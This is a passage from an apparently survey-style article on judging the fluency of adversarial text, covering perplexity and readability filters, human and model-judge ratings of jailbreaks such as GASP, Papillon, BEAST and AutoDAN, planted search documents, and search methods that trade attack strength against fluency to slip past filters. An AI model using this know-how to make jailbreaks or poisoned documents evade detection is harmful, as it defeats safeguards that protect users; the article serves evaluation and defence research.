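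They did use both remedies for a single prompt optimised against three models and ten requests. Its perplexity was between 106 and 124 under those three models and 242 under Llama-3-8B, which the search had not used. Some of that difference may come from Llama 3's tokenizer, which tends to cut text into longer pieces, but some probably arises because the search still overfitted to the models it used for scoring. Most of the prompt is a long series of unconnected English phrases. The remedies seem to have removed the loops without making the text coherent.

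### Text that is too predictable

Very low perplexity is a poor sign even when nobody is attacking a model. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied ways of making a model write about a chosen concept or avoid one, for example by changing its internal activations. They scored the output with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. When the concept was "carrot", five of their examples had these perplexities:

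| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Perplexity ranks the worst text best and a correct question last. The question scores poorly because it is short, which gives the scorer little context, and because "carrot" is unexpected after "the sound of the".

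Macocco and colleagues found the same problem across their whole experiment. They compared the average perplexity for 48 combinations of model and method with fluency ratings from a judge model, which had broadly agreed with human raters. The rank correlation was zero, so ranking the combinations by perplexity did not help identify which produced more fluent text. Some methods produced loops with very low perplexity, while another produced vivid, original sentences with high perplexity.

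A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with the fluency ratings. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, which is 0.17 for the repeated carrot text and 0.86 for the question. But it worked well mainly because the bad texts in this experiment were repetitive. A GCG suffix of 20 unrelated tokens would get the maximum ratio of 1, so the measure would not filter out that kind of gibberish.

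One way to catch both faults is to combine perplexity with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a Fluency-Diversity Rate for judging written explanations of a model's predictions:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}.$$

Dist<sub>2</sub> is the share of a text's word pairs that are distinct, and a higher rate is better. The repeated carrot text has 17 pairs, three of them distinct, and its rate is about 0.02. All six pairs in the question are distinct, and its rate is 0.26, so the question ranks above the carrot text, the reverse of their order by perplexity. Varied gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000 would score 0.11. But the formula doesn't help with blind spots. A varied but meaningless string with a perplexity of 17.6 would score 0.35, higher than the question.

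Even without obvious loops, a text can be more predictable than human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite machine-made text in a human style. Under GPT-2, the human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69, while Mistral-7B's rewrites had 9.03. Two smaller models scored about 27, much closer to the human figure. Because the goal was to imitate human writing, Mistral's lower score does not mean its rewrites were more natural than the human texts.

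Attacks can have lower perplexity than ordinary text, so a filter that flags high scores can miss them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents planted in a collection that a language model searches for answers. Under Llama-2-7B, genuine financial texts had an average perplexity of 20.1, while the planted ones averaged 11.4. A randomly chosen planted text would have higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one only about 20% of the time. Flagging low scores instead would mostly penalize the clearest genuine documents. The result depends on the subject, however. In a collection of general questions, the figure was 55%, close to chance.

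### Low-perplexity attacks that a model can spot

*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) compared a perplexity filter with a readability filter on BEAST, an older attack that builds its text from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. The perplexity filter used Llama-2-7B, and the readability filter used GPT-4o to rate each text's readability from 0 to 5. Zhang and colleagues set each filter to catch 80% of the attack texts and measured how much ordinary text it wrongly flagged.

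| Purpose of the BEAST text | Perplexity filter | Readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a document in a search collection | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaking a model | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Getting past a safety filter | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A perplexity threshold low enough to catch 80% of the jailbreak prompts would also flag 99% of the ordinary ones. This may be partly because the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly short instructions, and short texts tend to have high perplexity. But GPT-4o could still tell most of the attacks from ordinary prompts, so the attacks had some flaw that perplexity did not measure.

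Asking a model to judge readability isn't a complete solution either. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to pass a readability check as well, and the GPT-4o filter's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 25% against its jailbreak prompts.

### Why good text can score badly

Linguists have long distinguished a sentence's probability from its grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's famous example from 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical, although nobody would expect to read it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the difference with a simple model of how people produce text. A writer has a message *m* and puts it into words either according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then

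$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The last factor is the probability that anyone would want to express that message, and it can outweigh the grammar. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than several.

Hu and colleagues tested this explanation on large collections of sentences, with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. When two sentences differed only in one grammatical error, the models gave the correct one a higher probability about 80% of the time. The results were weaker when the researchers pooled all the sentences and looked for a score that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones. No score ranked a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

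One of the scores they tried was the average log-probability per token, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Another was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which corrects for rare words by subtracting each token's general log-frequency:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log P(w_n \mid w_{<n}) - \log P(w_n)\right).$$

These two generally did better than the others, but neither separated the sentences well. Perplexity is therefore more reliable for comparing two wordings of the same request than for comparing prompts on different topics, as happens with a fixed threshold or in a study that compares a role-play about a dragon with a plain question.

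Language models seem to hold more information about grammar than their probabilities reflect. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers, on a model's internal activations to recognise grammatical sentences. The probes did this better than the model's own string probabilities, and their scores correlated only moderately with those probabilities.

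Trivial features of a text can also affect its perplexity more than they should. When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from their Wikipedia passages, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. In another test, the two sentences of a passage about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 together. Many users leave off the final full stop and send a single sentence, so a natural prompt can easily look less fluent than an edited paragraph.

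### Readable in Finnish, gibberish to the filter

Perplexity comparisons between languages are even less reliable. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports perplexities for XNLI, a collection of English sentences with translations. The Hindi translations scored as the most fluent and the English originals as the least. In a second collection, German ranked first and Arabic last. The translators are unlikely to have consistently written better than the original writers, so the ranking probably reflects the scorer and its tokenizer.

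The bigram filter from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* rejected over two thirds of the requests translated into Finnish but none of those translated into Chinese. The researchers attribute much of the difference to morphology, the way a language builds its word forms. Finnish words take many different endings, so many of the language's token pairs are rare. On average, the filter rejected 41.8% of requests in the six languages the researchers class as morphologically hard and 15.5% in the six they class as simple.

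Script may explain the figures for individual languages better. Polish, Czech and Russian are related languages with similarly rich word endings, but the filter rejected 52.3% of the Polish requests, 51.7% of the Czech ones and only 1.0% of those in Russian, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet. The rate was at most 1.0% for all four languages in non-Latin scripts and at least 17.3% for every language in Latin script except English. Llama 2's tokenizer often cuts non-Latin scripts into single characters or bytes, which would explain the pattern.

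The low figures show that the filter would seldom block an ordinary request in Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Russian, although zero blocked out of 300 requests in a language is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. To find out whether the filter also stops gibberish in those languages, researchers would have to test it on scrambled text, such as scrambled Chinese. The GCG suffixes it blocked are evidence that it stops gibberish in English.

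## How do people, grammar checkers and model judges rate readability?

Researchers can ask people to rate how readable a prompt is. That takes time and money, so many use a grammar checker or a language model instead. With any of these, the result depends on the exact question and on what else the rater sees. Surveys for two jailbreak attacks, GASP and Papillon, are weak on both points, and research on an older kind of attack offers a better design.

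### Picking the most readable of four prompts

In *GASP*, Basani and Zhang (2024) presented an attack in which a language model writes plain English endings for harmful requests. They asked 52 people, mostly university students, to compare 20 prompts, five each from this attack, GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, an earlier attack that also trains a model to write suffixes. The participants didn't know which attack had produced which prompt.

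All four prompts in Basani and Zhang's sample question open with the same request for malware to use against a financial institution. The GCG prompt ends in a string of word fragments, the AutoDAN prompt in clumsy instructions with an unfilled placeholder, and the AdvPrompter prompt in rambling remarks about software. The GASP prompt adds a single clause that gives the request a respectable purpose. Participants picked the one prompt they found "the most readable / human-like", then marked one or more as the most suspicious, meaning it might get past an AI system's safeguards.

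Basani and Zhang report that 79.23% of their 52 participants found GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16.15% chose AdvPrompter's. These figures are probably shares of choices rather than of people, because they match 206 and 42 of the 260 choices that 52 people make in five questions. No whole number of people out of 52 gives 79.23%, since 41 would be 78.85% and 42 would be 80.77%. Counting by choices would leave only 12 for GCG and AutoDAN together.

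GASP clearly won the survey, but respondents had to pick the most readable of four prompts, and the best of four may still read badly. Basani and Zhang also left out PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt. These would have been harder to beat than the attacks in the survey, because a model rater scored them about level with GASP.

Five prompts per attack is a small sample, however many people read them. If a fifth of an attack's prompts read badly, five prompts chosen at random will all read well about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33). The prompts in the sample question had also worked on an easy target, Falcon-7B. By Basani and Zhang's own judge, GASP succeeded within ten attempts on every test request against Falcon-7B and on 64% against Llama 2. Some of their published prompts against GPT-3.5 are much less tidy, stringing together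 several overlapping purposes and repeating phrases.

The result on suspicion is harder to interpret. Basani and Zhang report that only 10.24% of participants considered GASP's prompts suspicious, but 10.24% of either 52 people or 260 answers is not a whole number. The figure may be GASP's share of all the marks for suspicion. Since participants could mark several prompts per question, they would then have marked at least 10.24% of the GASP prompts, and possibly a much larger share.

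A moderator's task is quite different from the survey's. A moderator sees messages one at a time, most of them harmless, and has to notice when something is wrong. All four prompts in the sample question openly ask for malware, so a moderator would recognize them as attacks no matter how they ended. All 20 prompts in the survey were attacks, so it can't show whether people would tell a GASP prompt from an ordinary message.

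Basani and Zhang were testing their own method, although hiding the source of each prompt reduced the risk of bias. The attack also partly selected for readability, because a language model scores each attempt during the search on 21 questions, one of which is whether a human could understand the prompt. When Basani and Zhang removed that question and reran the attack on ten requests, it still succeeded on nine, the same as before. Including the question therefore caused no visible drop in the success rate, though ten requests are too few to reveal a small one.

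### Generated prompts against handwritten ones

*Papillon* (2024) describes an attack in which a language model writes short fictional scenarios around a harmful question and then modifies the ones that work. Thirty volunteers rated 50 of its prompts and 50 handwritten jailbreaks for the same questions. The prompts came in random order and a uniform format, and the volunteers scored them from 1 to 5 on two scales. The averages were as follows:

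| Scale | Handwritten | Papillon |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Naturalness | 3.66 | 4.60 |

Naturalness here means how readable the prompt is. Interpretability means how easily the volunteer can see why the prompt gets the model to comply. High interpretability is a questionable goal for a stealthy attack, because a prompt whose trick is obvious would score well but also be easy for a reviewer to catch.

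Papillon's lead of almost a full point on naturalness may be partly due to length. The handwritten prompts came from a collection used by an earlier attack, whose successful prompts can exceed 300 words, while Papillon by default limits a new scenario to 200 tokens. Handwritten jailbreaks are also a weak baseline for naturalness, since few people would mistake a typical one for an everyday request. Volunteers might have rated real users' prompts higher than either set.

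The results table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how much the volunteers agreed. It also contains errors. Its row labels seem to belong to a different table, and it gives the average naturalness of all prompts as 4.03. The two groups of prompts are the same size and average 3.66 and 4.60, so the overall average should be 4.13.

### Adding ordinary texts to the survey

The older kind of attack swaps words in a text so that a classifier mislabels it, for example by labelling a negative film review as positive. The altered text is supposed to keep its meaning and look untouched. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine such attacks. Only six earlier papers had reported human judgments of both the meaning and the naturalness of such texts, and five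 of those used fewer than ten participants.

Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. No one saw two versions of the same review at this stage. For each review, participants judged whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was on a scale of 1 to 4, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed.

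In the second part, participants saw four more altered reviews, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and tried to find the changed words. In the third part, they saw these reviews next to the originals for the first time and said whether the changes had introduced grammar errors or affected the meaning. This order matters because a person who has seen the original can spot changes they would otherwise miss.

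Participants misjudged the sentiment of 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the originals, which served as a control, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the error rate on altered reviews. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. For two of them, people judged only 55.4% of the altered reviews correctly, little better than guessing, while for another they judged 87.5% correctly, about the same as for the originals.

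Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews, and they found 52.38% of the changed words. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people suspected the originals, which the questionnaire also recorded. Both figures are probably higher than they would be outside a survey. Dyrmishi and colleagues explained at the start that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words, so participants were looking for odd words, while someone reading an email gets no such warning.

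Recruitment was also broader than in the GASP survey. About half of the participants came through a paid online platform, where they had to pass two attention checks. The sample included 136 native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 people with professional proficiency and 59 with limited proficiency. The percentages are for reviews with swapped words and can't be applied to jailbreaks, but the design doesn't depend on the type of attack.

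The wording of a survey question can also change the ratings. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) criticise surveys that ask how "similar" an altered text is to the original, because people may rate two sentences as similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the changes had preserved the meaning. Two attacks whose inventors had described them as preserving meaning averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that stands for "agree".

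Morris and colleagues also treat grammar and suspicion separately. One attack turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but a strange thing to write about a film. What seems strange depends on the setting. A sentence that looks normal in a child's homework might stand out in an academic paper, and a page of detailed instructions would be normal from a developer setting up a chatbot but unusual from someone asking about the weather. Anyone asking raters to judge naturalness should therefore tell them the setting.

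### Counting grammar errors

Morris and colleagues prefer software to human raters for checking grammar, because grammar follows rules. They used LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of handwritten rules for English. LanguageTool also uses statistics to find uncommon word sequences and a language model's perplexity to find commonly confused words, so its error counts partly depend on perplexity.

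One study ran a grammar checker on reviews before and after two attacks that replace words with synonyms. With one of the attacks, TextFooler, half of the altered reviews had more errors than the originals. Across both attacks, the total number of errors rose by 39%, and many of the new ones were types that people almost never make. In one case, TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

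People also introduce errors when they try to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers substituted words by hand, and LanguageTool still found more errors after the substitutions in 34.7% of cases. A rise in the error count is therefore poor evidence that a machine wrote a text. The types of error are probably more informative. A missing apostrophe is typical of human writing, and a message with no errors may be less typical of ordinary users than one with two typos.

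Error counts are also unreliable for the least readable texts, because most grammar rules describe a particular mistake in an otherwise recognisable sentence, such as a plural subject with a singular verb. "Window because seven happily of" contains no misspelt word and no recognisable sentence, so a checker might find fewer errors in it than in a hastily typed but clear question. The word fragments in a GCG suffix would at least trigger the spelling rules.

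Prompt length also distorts error counts. With one error per hundred tokens, an AutoDAN prompt of 1,000 tokens would have ten errors, as many as a 40-token GCG prompt in which every fourth token was wrong. An error rate per hundred words would avoid this. Many jailbreaks also have no original version, so a researcher can't subtract the errors that were there before the attack.

An attacker can also use the grammar checker. Morris and colleagues built a version of TextFooler that checked grammar at every step of its search and set stricter limits on changes of meaning. People found the resulting texts less noticeable and closer to the original meaning, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The grammar check was only one of the new limits, so the whole drop can't be attributed to it. A limit on grammar could also reduce a jailbreak's success far less, because a jailbreak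 can be worded much more freely than an attack that may only swap words in a given review. Once a search has used a checker, a low error count from the same checker is weak evidence that the text is good.

### Acceptability, gibberish and coherence

An acceptability classifier is trained on sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and it estimates the probability that people would accept a new sentence. It can reject a jumble of correctly spelt words that a rule-based checker would let through, because it does not rely on a list of known mistakes. But it normally judges single sentences, and its training examples are often short ones from linguistics textbooks and articles, so its score for a 500-token prompt with headings, lists and dialogue is hard to interpret.

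Gibberish detectors are classifiers with the simpler task of separating ordinary text from noise such as random keystrokes or shuffled words. A detector trained on suitable examples would probably catch most GCG suffixes but not AutoDAN's readable templates. It might also wrongly flag computer code, serial numbers or a language missing from its training data.

Neither kind of classifier would necessarily detect that a text's sentences are unrelated. For example, *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on search systems that makes an irrelevant document rank high for a query by adding a passage from another document and replacing some words with synonyms. In the paper's case studies, the query was about the president of a community college, and some of the added passages explained the verb "linger". Every sentence could be good English, but a reader would still be puzzled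 by the dictionary entry.

Wei and colleagues tested coherence with a model that judges whether one sentence plausibly follows another. In a collection of longer documents, natural texts scored an average of 0.82 and their altered texts 0.81. They take this as evidence that the additions are hard to detect. It could equally mean that the model is bad at detecting a change of subject. To tell which, they would have to check whether the model gives low scores to documents joined at random.

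### How the instructions change a model's rating

The most flexible automatic method is to give a language model a text and a rubric, a set of written instructions for scoring it. Basani and Zhang and Wei and colleagues both did this. So did Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, who studied sabotage rather than adversarial prompts. They flipped individual bits in a model's memory to make it answer wrongly but fluently, and then had GPT-4o rate the answers. The three rubrics differ in almost every respect:

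| | Basani and Zhang | Wei and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Jailbreak prompts | Documents altered to rank high in a search | Answers from sabotaged models |
| Judge | Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
| Criteria | Coherence, fluency, clarity, conciseness | Fluency and readability, regardless of meaning | Readability, fluency and naturalness, regardless of coherence or truth |

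Xu and colleagues tell the judge to be as generous as possible. A text with clear grammar errors, or even one with no meaning, should get 60 to 80 points if the judge can recognise words that could form a sentence. In one of their examples, "Superposition compute bit quantum use" gets 60.

Wei and colleagues use a scale on which 1 means the text is almost incomprehensible and 2 means it has errors that hinder understanding. The same five words would presumably score 1 or 2. Rescaled to 0–100, that is 0 or 25 points instead of 60, and the difference is due entirely to the instructions.

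Judges do not always follow their instructions, however. Xu and colleagues also rated answers from a cruder sabotage method that produced strings of programming terms and word fragments. These answers contained some recognisable words, which should have earned them a few points under such a lenient rubric, but they averaged 0. The rubric separates complete gibberish from sentences, as intended, but does not separate good sentences from bad ones well.

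In the study's main result, the sabotage reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%, while the naturalness of its answers fell only from 66.0 to 63.0. However, a score of 63 is barely above the score for jumbled words, so the small drop is weak evidence that the damaged model wrote almost as well as before. Even the undamaged model got only 66.0, perhaps because answers to mathematics problems contain many numbers and formulas. On a reading comprehension test, naturalness fell much further, from 88.3 to 68.2.

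Basani and Zhang had their judge rate 100 prompts from each attack. GASP averaged 0.94, TAP and PAIR scored about the same, and GCG and AutoDAN scored far lower. According to the explanations they requested from the judge, GASP lost points mainly for length, when the attack joined five or more suffixes, and AutoDAN lost them for being wordy and cumbersome.

These deductions result from including conciseness among the criteria. Conciseness is a reasonable criterion if readability means how much effort a text takes to read, but it is a poor guide to whether a person might have written the text, since people often write long messages. AutoDAN's templates might score much better under the rubric from Wei and colleagues, which does not include length. Wei and colleagues also told their judge to disregard meaning. A judge that rated coherence would probably have penalised the passages they pasted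 into their documents.

Wei and colleagues applied several measures to the same texts, which makes it possible to see whether the measures agree. They took 32 documents from each attack and compared theirs with MCARA, an earlier method:

| Measure | SentAttack | MCARA | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency rating (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.81 | MCARA |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.1 | MCARA |
| Grammar errors found by two checkers | 127 | 138 | SentAttack |

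The measures disagree about which attack produces better text, but the differences are all too small to mean much. A gap of 0.04 across 32 documents is little more than one rating point in total. The error count adds together the results of two commercial checkers, Chegg and Grammarly, so an error that both found may count twice. Wei and colleagues see a favourable balance between naturalness and attack strength, but the two methods look about equal on naturalness alone.

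### Do model judges agree with people?

The model judge that Macocco and colleagues used broadly agreed with human raters. The students and the model rater in Basani and Zhang's survey also agreed, both preferring GASP's prompts to those of GCG and AutoDAN. But the survey covered only four attacks, and one of them produces obvious gibberish that almost any sensible judge would rank near the bottom.

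A judge for research on fluent attacks has to make finer distinctions, for example between a GASP prompt and a TAP prompt. The model rater gave both attacks nearly full marks. Perhaps their prompts are equally readable, or perhaps both scored too close to the scale's maximum of 1 for a difference to show. Human ratings of the TAP and PAIR prompts would have helped to settle this.

Unlike ordinary essays, adversarial prompts contain instructions, which a model judge might follow instead of rating the text. The judge might also refuse because the request is harmful. Basani and Zhang reduced the risk of refusal by using an uncensored model, but such a model might still follow the instructions, and a small uncensored model from 2023 may be a worse judge of style than a current commercial one. An attacker can also optimise against a judge, as Zhang and colleagues did with their readability filter.

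### What a sound rating protocol would contain

A sound protocol would measure readability, naturalness and suspicion separately. To test readability, researchers could have raters explain the prompt's request in their own words, which is harder to fake than a rating. For naturalness, they could ask how likely an ordinary user of a particular service is to write the prompt. For suspicion, they could ask whether raters would report it, without first explaining what an attack looks like.

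Raters would see prompts of similar length, one at a time and in mixed order. Some would be ordinary prompts, some harmful requests in plain words, and some the same harmful requests rewritten by the attack. Suppose raters report 5% of the ordinary prompts, 70% of the plain harmful requests and 75% of the attacks as suspicious. The attack's wording would then add only five percentage points, and nearly all of the suspicion would come from what the prompts ask for. A survey of attacks alone would produce only the 75% figure and wrongly suggest that the wording is highly suspicious.

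The survey should use a random sample of the prompts that count towards the attack success rate (ASR), including prompts against the hardest targets. Otherwise an attack could get its ASR from one set of prompts and its readability score from another. Each attack needs dozens of prompts rather than five, since extra raters can't make up for a small sample of prompts. Several people should rate each prompt without knowing its source, and the raters should include people who read less well than university students.

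The results should include the spread of the scores and a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance. A common one for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of prompts on which they agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each call 90% of the prompts natural and agree on 85% of them. That sounds good, but by chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Kappa is then only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

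A model judge could then extend the ratings to thousands of prompts that people have no time to read. Researchers would first compare its scores with the human ratings, separately for gibberish and for fluent prompts, because good agreement on gibberish can hide poor agreement on fluent prompts. They would publish the full rubric and repeat the scoring with a differently worded one to see whether the attacks' ranking changes. The judge should also be a different model from any that the attack used during its search. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with human ratings whenever a new attack produced a kind of text that the judge had not rated before.

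## How is fluency built into the search for an attack?

People can't rate the thousands of candidates in an automatic search, so searches for fluent attacks usually rely on a language model's token probabilities. They can penalize high perplexity, reject every candidate whose perplexity exceeds a fixed limit, or propose only high-probability tokens. Each method involves a trade-off, and many attacks combine methods.

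### A penalty for high perplexity

Jain and colleagues used a weighted sum of the two goals. With a weight *a* between 0 and 1, the search minimises

$$\text{total loss} = (1-a) \times \text{attack loss} + a \times \log \text{PPL}.$$

The attack loss is whatever the search would minimise anyway, such as GCG's loss for an agreeable opening. Suppose candidate A has an attack loss of 0.5 and a log perplexity of 9, which is a perplexity of about 8,100. Candidate B has an attack loss of 1.2 and a log perplexity of 4, a perplexity of about 55. A is the stronger attack and B the more fluent one, and the weight decides between them:

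| Weight *a* | Total loss of A | Total loss of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.34 | A |
| 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.48 | A |
| 0.15 | 1.78 | 1.62 | B |
| 0.20 | 2.20 | 1.76 | B |

The switch happens at a weight of about 0.12, where the search accepts a rise of 0.14 in attack loss for each drop of 1 in log perplexity.

A search with a single weight therefore finds only one compromise between fluency and attack strength. A researcher who tried only 0.05 would conclude that strong attacks are gibberish, and one who tried only 0.20 would see a fluent but weaker attack. Both would miss a candidate C with a log perplexity of 6.5 and an attack loss of 0.7, because the search would choose it only at weights between about 0.07 and 0.17. To measure how much fluency weakens attacks, researchers need the whole *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts for which no other prompt is better on one goal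 without being worse on the other.

Trying many weights can still miss part of the frontier. If C's attack loss were 1.0 instead of 0.7, it would still be more fluent than A and stronger than B, but no weight would select it. On a plot of the two losses, C would lie above the straight line between A and B, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects such a point.

A fluency penalty also doesn't guarantee that the resulting prompt will pass a particular filter. A penalty weight that suits one target may be far too strong or too weak for another, because attack losses differ in scale.

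### A fixed limit

A hard limit works the same way a filter does. If the search rejects every prompt with a perplexity above 1,000, it rules out A. It then chooses C over B because C has the lower attack loss, 1.0, and B's better fluency doesn't count. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes attacks adapted in this way to its bigram filter. The adapted version of GCG samples only token swaps that pass the filter. Another adapted attack tries random swaps and accepts one only if it passes the filter and lowers the attack loss.

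Once a prompt meets the fluency limit, the search does not favor more fluent versions, so the result may still read badly, especially if the limit is lenient. The search can also miss a good prompt if every way of reaching it passes through a string that fails the filter. A random starting suffix usually fails, so in the random-swap attack, the researchers first had to change the failing parts until the suffix passed.

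### Proposing only likely tokens

The third method builds fluency into the choice of candidates. BEAST, for example, adds likely tokens at the end of a text and keeps the versions that work best as attacks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, also wrote their attack from left to right. (Their method shares only its name with the AutoDAN that evolves handwritten jailbreaks.) They scored each possible next token *x* by

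$$w \log p(\text{agreeable opening} \mid \text{text} + x) + \log p(x \mid \text{text}),$$

where *w* sets the importance of the attack.

With this sum, the attack objective influences the choice of token mainly where several tokens would be readable. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, many words could follow "by", but after "by inject" the only readable choice is usually "ing". Suppose the two most likely tokens after "by" have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18. Their log-probabilities differ by only 0.1, so even a slight advantage for the attack determines which is chosen. If "ing" has a probability of 0.97 after "by inject" and the next most likely token has 0.001, the gap is 6.9, and fluency determines the choice.

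Such a search excludes all strings to which the language model assigns low probability, even those that might work well as attacks. If it only adds tokens at the end, it also can't revise earlier words to suit later ones.

An experiment unrelated to jailbreaks suggests that building fluency into the search need not weaken it much. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) searched for short prompts that strongly activate chosen *latents* in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A latent is a direction in the model's internal activity that ideally stands for one concept, such as magnets. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 latents, and a search based on BEAST on the other 43.6%. GCG did better in the model's early layers and the BEAST search in the last ones. The two searches had different computing budgets, so the comparison is only rough.

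### Keeping a frontier of prompts

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, developed a search that explores many trade-offs at once, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It was also meant for studying a model's internals rather than for jailbreaks. For a prompt *t*, EPO maximises

$$f(t) - \lambda \log \text{PPL}(t),$$

where *f(t)* is the activation of some part of the model, or its preference for a chosen next word. This is the weighted loss again in another form, with λ in place of *a*/(1 − *a*).

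Thompson and colleagues had no reliable way to choose the weight λ in advance, because the best value depends on the target and on how fluent the prompt needs to be. EPO therefore uses eight values from 0.1 to 10 and keeps one prompt for each. In every round, it changes single tokens in all the prompts, pools the results, and picks the best prompt in the pool for each value of λ. A prompt found under one weight can therefore replace the one kept for another.

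One of their tests looked for 12-token prompts after which Pythia-12B, an open research model, would predict the word "dog". The prompts themselves could not contain the word. The score compares "dog" with the likeliest other word, and a positive score means that "dog" is the model's first choice. The frontier included these prompts:

| Perplexity | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 |
| 91 | 0.97 |
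| 208 | 3.24 |
| 341 | 3.59 |
| 6,718 | 4.57 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 |

Most of the gains come at the fluent end. Between perplexities of 72 and 91, the search changed only the last word, from "a" to "your", and this made "dog" the top prediction. Raising perplexity from 341 to 18,840 increased the score by only about 1 more. For comparison, 12-token passages from Pythia's training text have a perplexity of about 40 at the mean log perplexity and about 121 at one standard deviation above it.

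A jailbreak either succeeds or fails, so the same trade-off curve could imply different losses of attack success, depending on the score needed to succeed. If an easy target required only a score of 0, the fluent prompts would do as well as the gibberish. If a harder target required a score of 4, only the gibberish would work.

Keeping a frontier divides the search's computation among several goals, leaving less for each. When Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG and EPO on activation alone, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents. They had run GCG from six independent starting points and taken the best result, while EPO's prompts tend to become minor variations of one another.

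Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite ranking in *ContextBench*. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the 205 latents they tested, but they counted only prompts within a set range of perplexity, and most of GCG's prompts fell outside it. Even that range was generous, running from a log perplexity of 3 to 9 (a perplexity of about 20 to 8,100), so it would admit candidate A.

### Why single swaps get stuck

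GCG and EPO change one token at a time, which makes fluency harder to achieve. Suppose a tokenizer splits "walrus" into "wal" and "rus", and "falcon" into "fal" and "con". To replace one animal with the other, the search has to pass through "falrus" or "walcon", which aren't words. If the broken word lowers one token's log probability by 12 in a 20-token prompt, log perplexity rises by 0.6. With a weight of 0.2 on log perplexity, the search keeps the half-finished swap only if it lowers the attack loss by at least 0.12. Otherwise the search rejects it and never reaches "falcon", even if "falcon" would be better for both fluency and attack strength.

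Thompson and colleagues describe this trap in their own method, EPO. To escape it, EPO regularly discards all its prompts but one and rebuilds the frontier from there. The results still depend heavily on the random starting point. In 60 runs on the same neuron from different starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 overall, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a log perplexity below 5. A frontier from one run may therefore reflect the starting point more than the limits of fluent text.

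They also compared EPO with searching 100 million tokens of existing text for the passages that best matched a random direction in the model's activity. Without a fluency limit, EPO found better matches. When they counted only EPO's prompts with a log perplexity below 6, the existing text did slightly better, so EPO had evidently missed some good fluent inputs.

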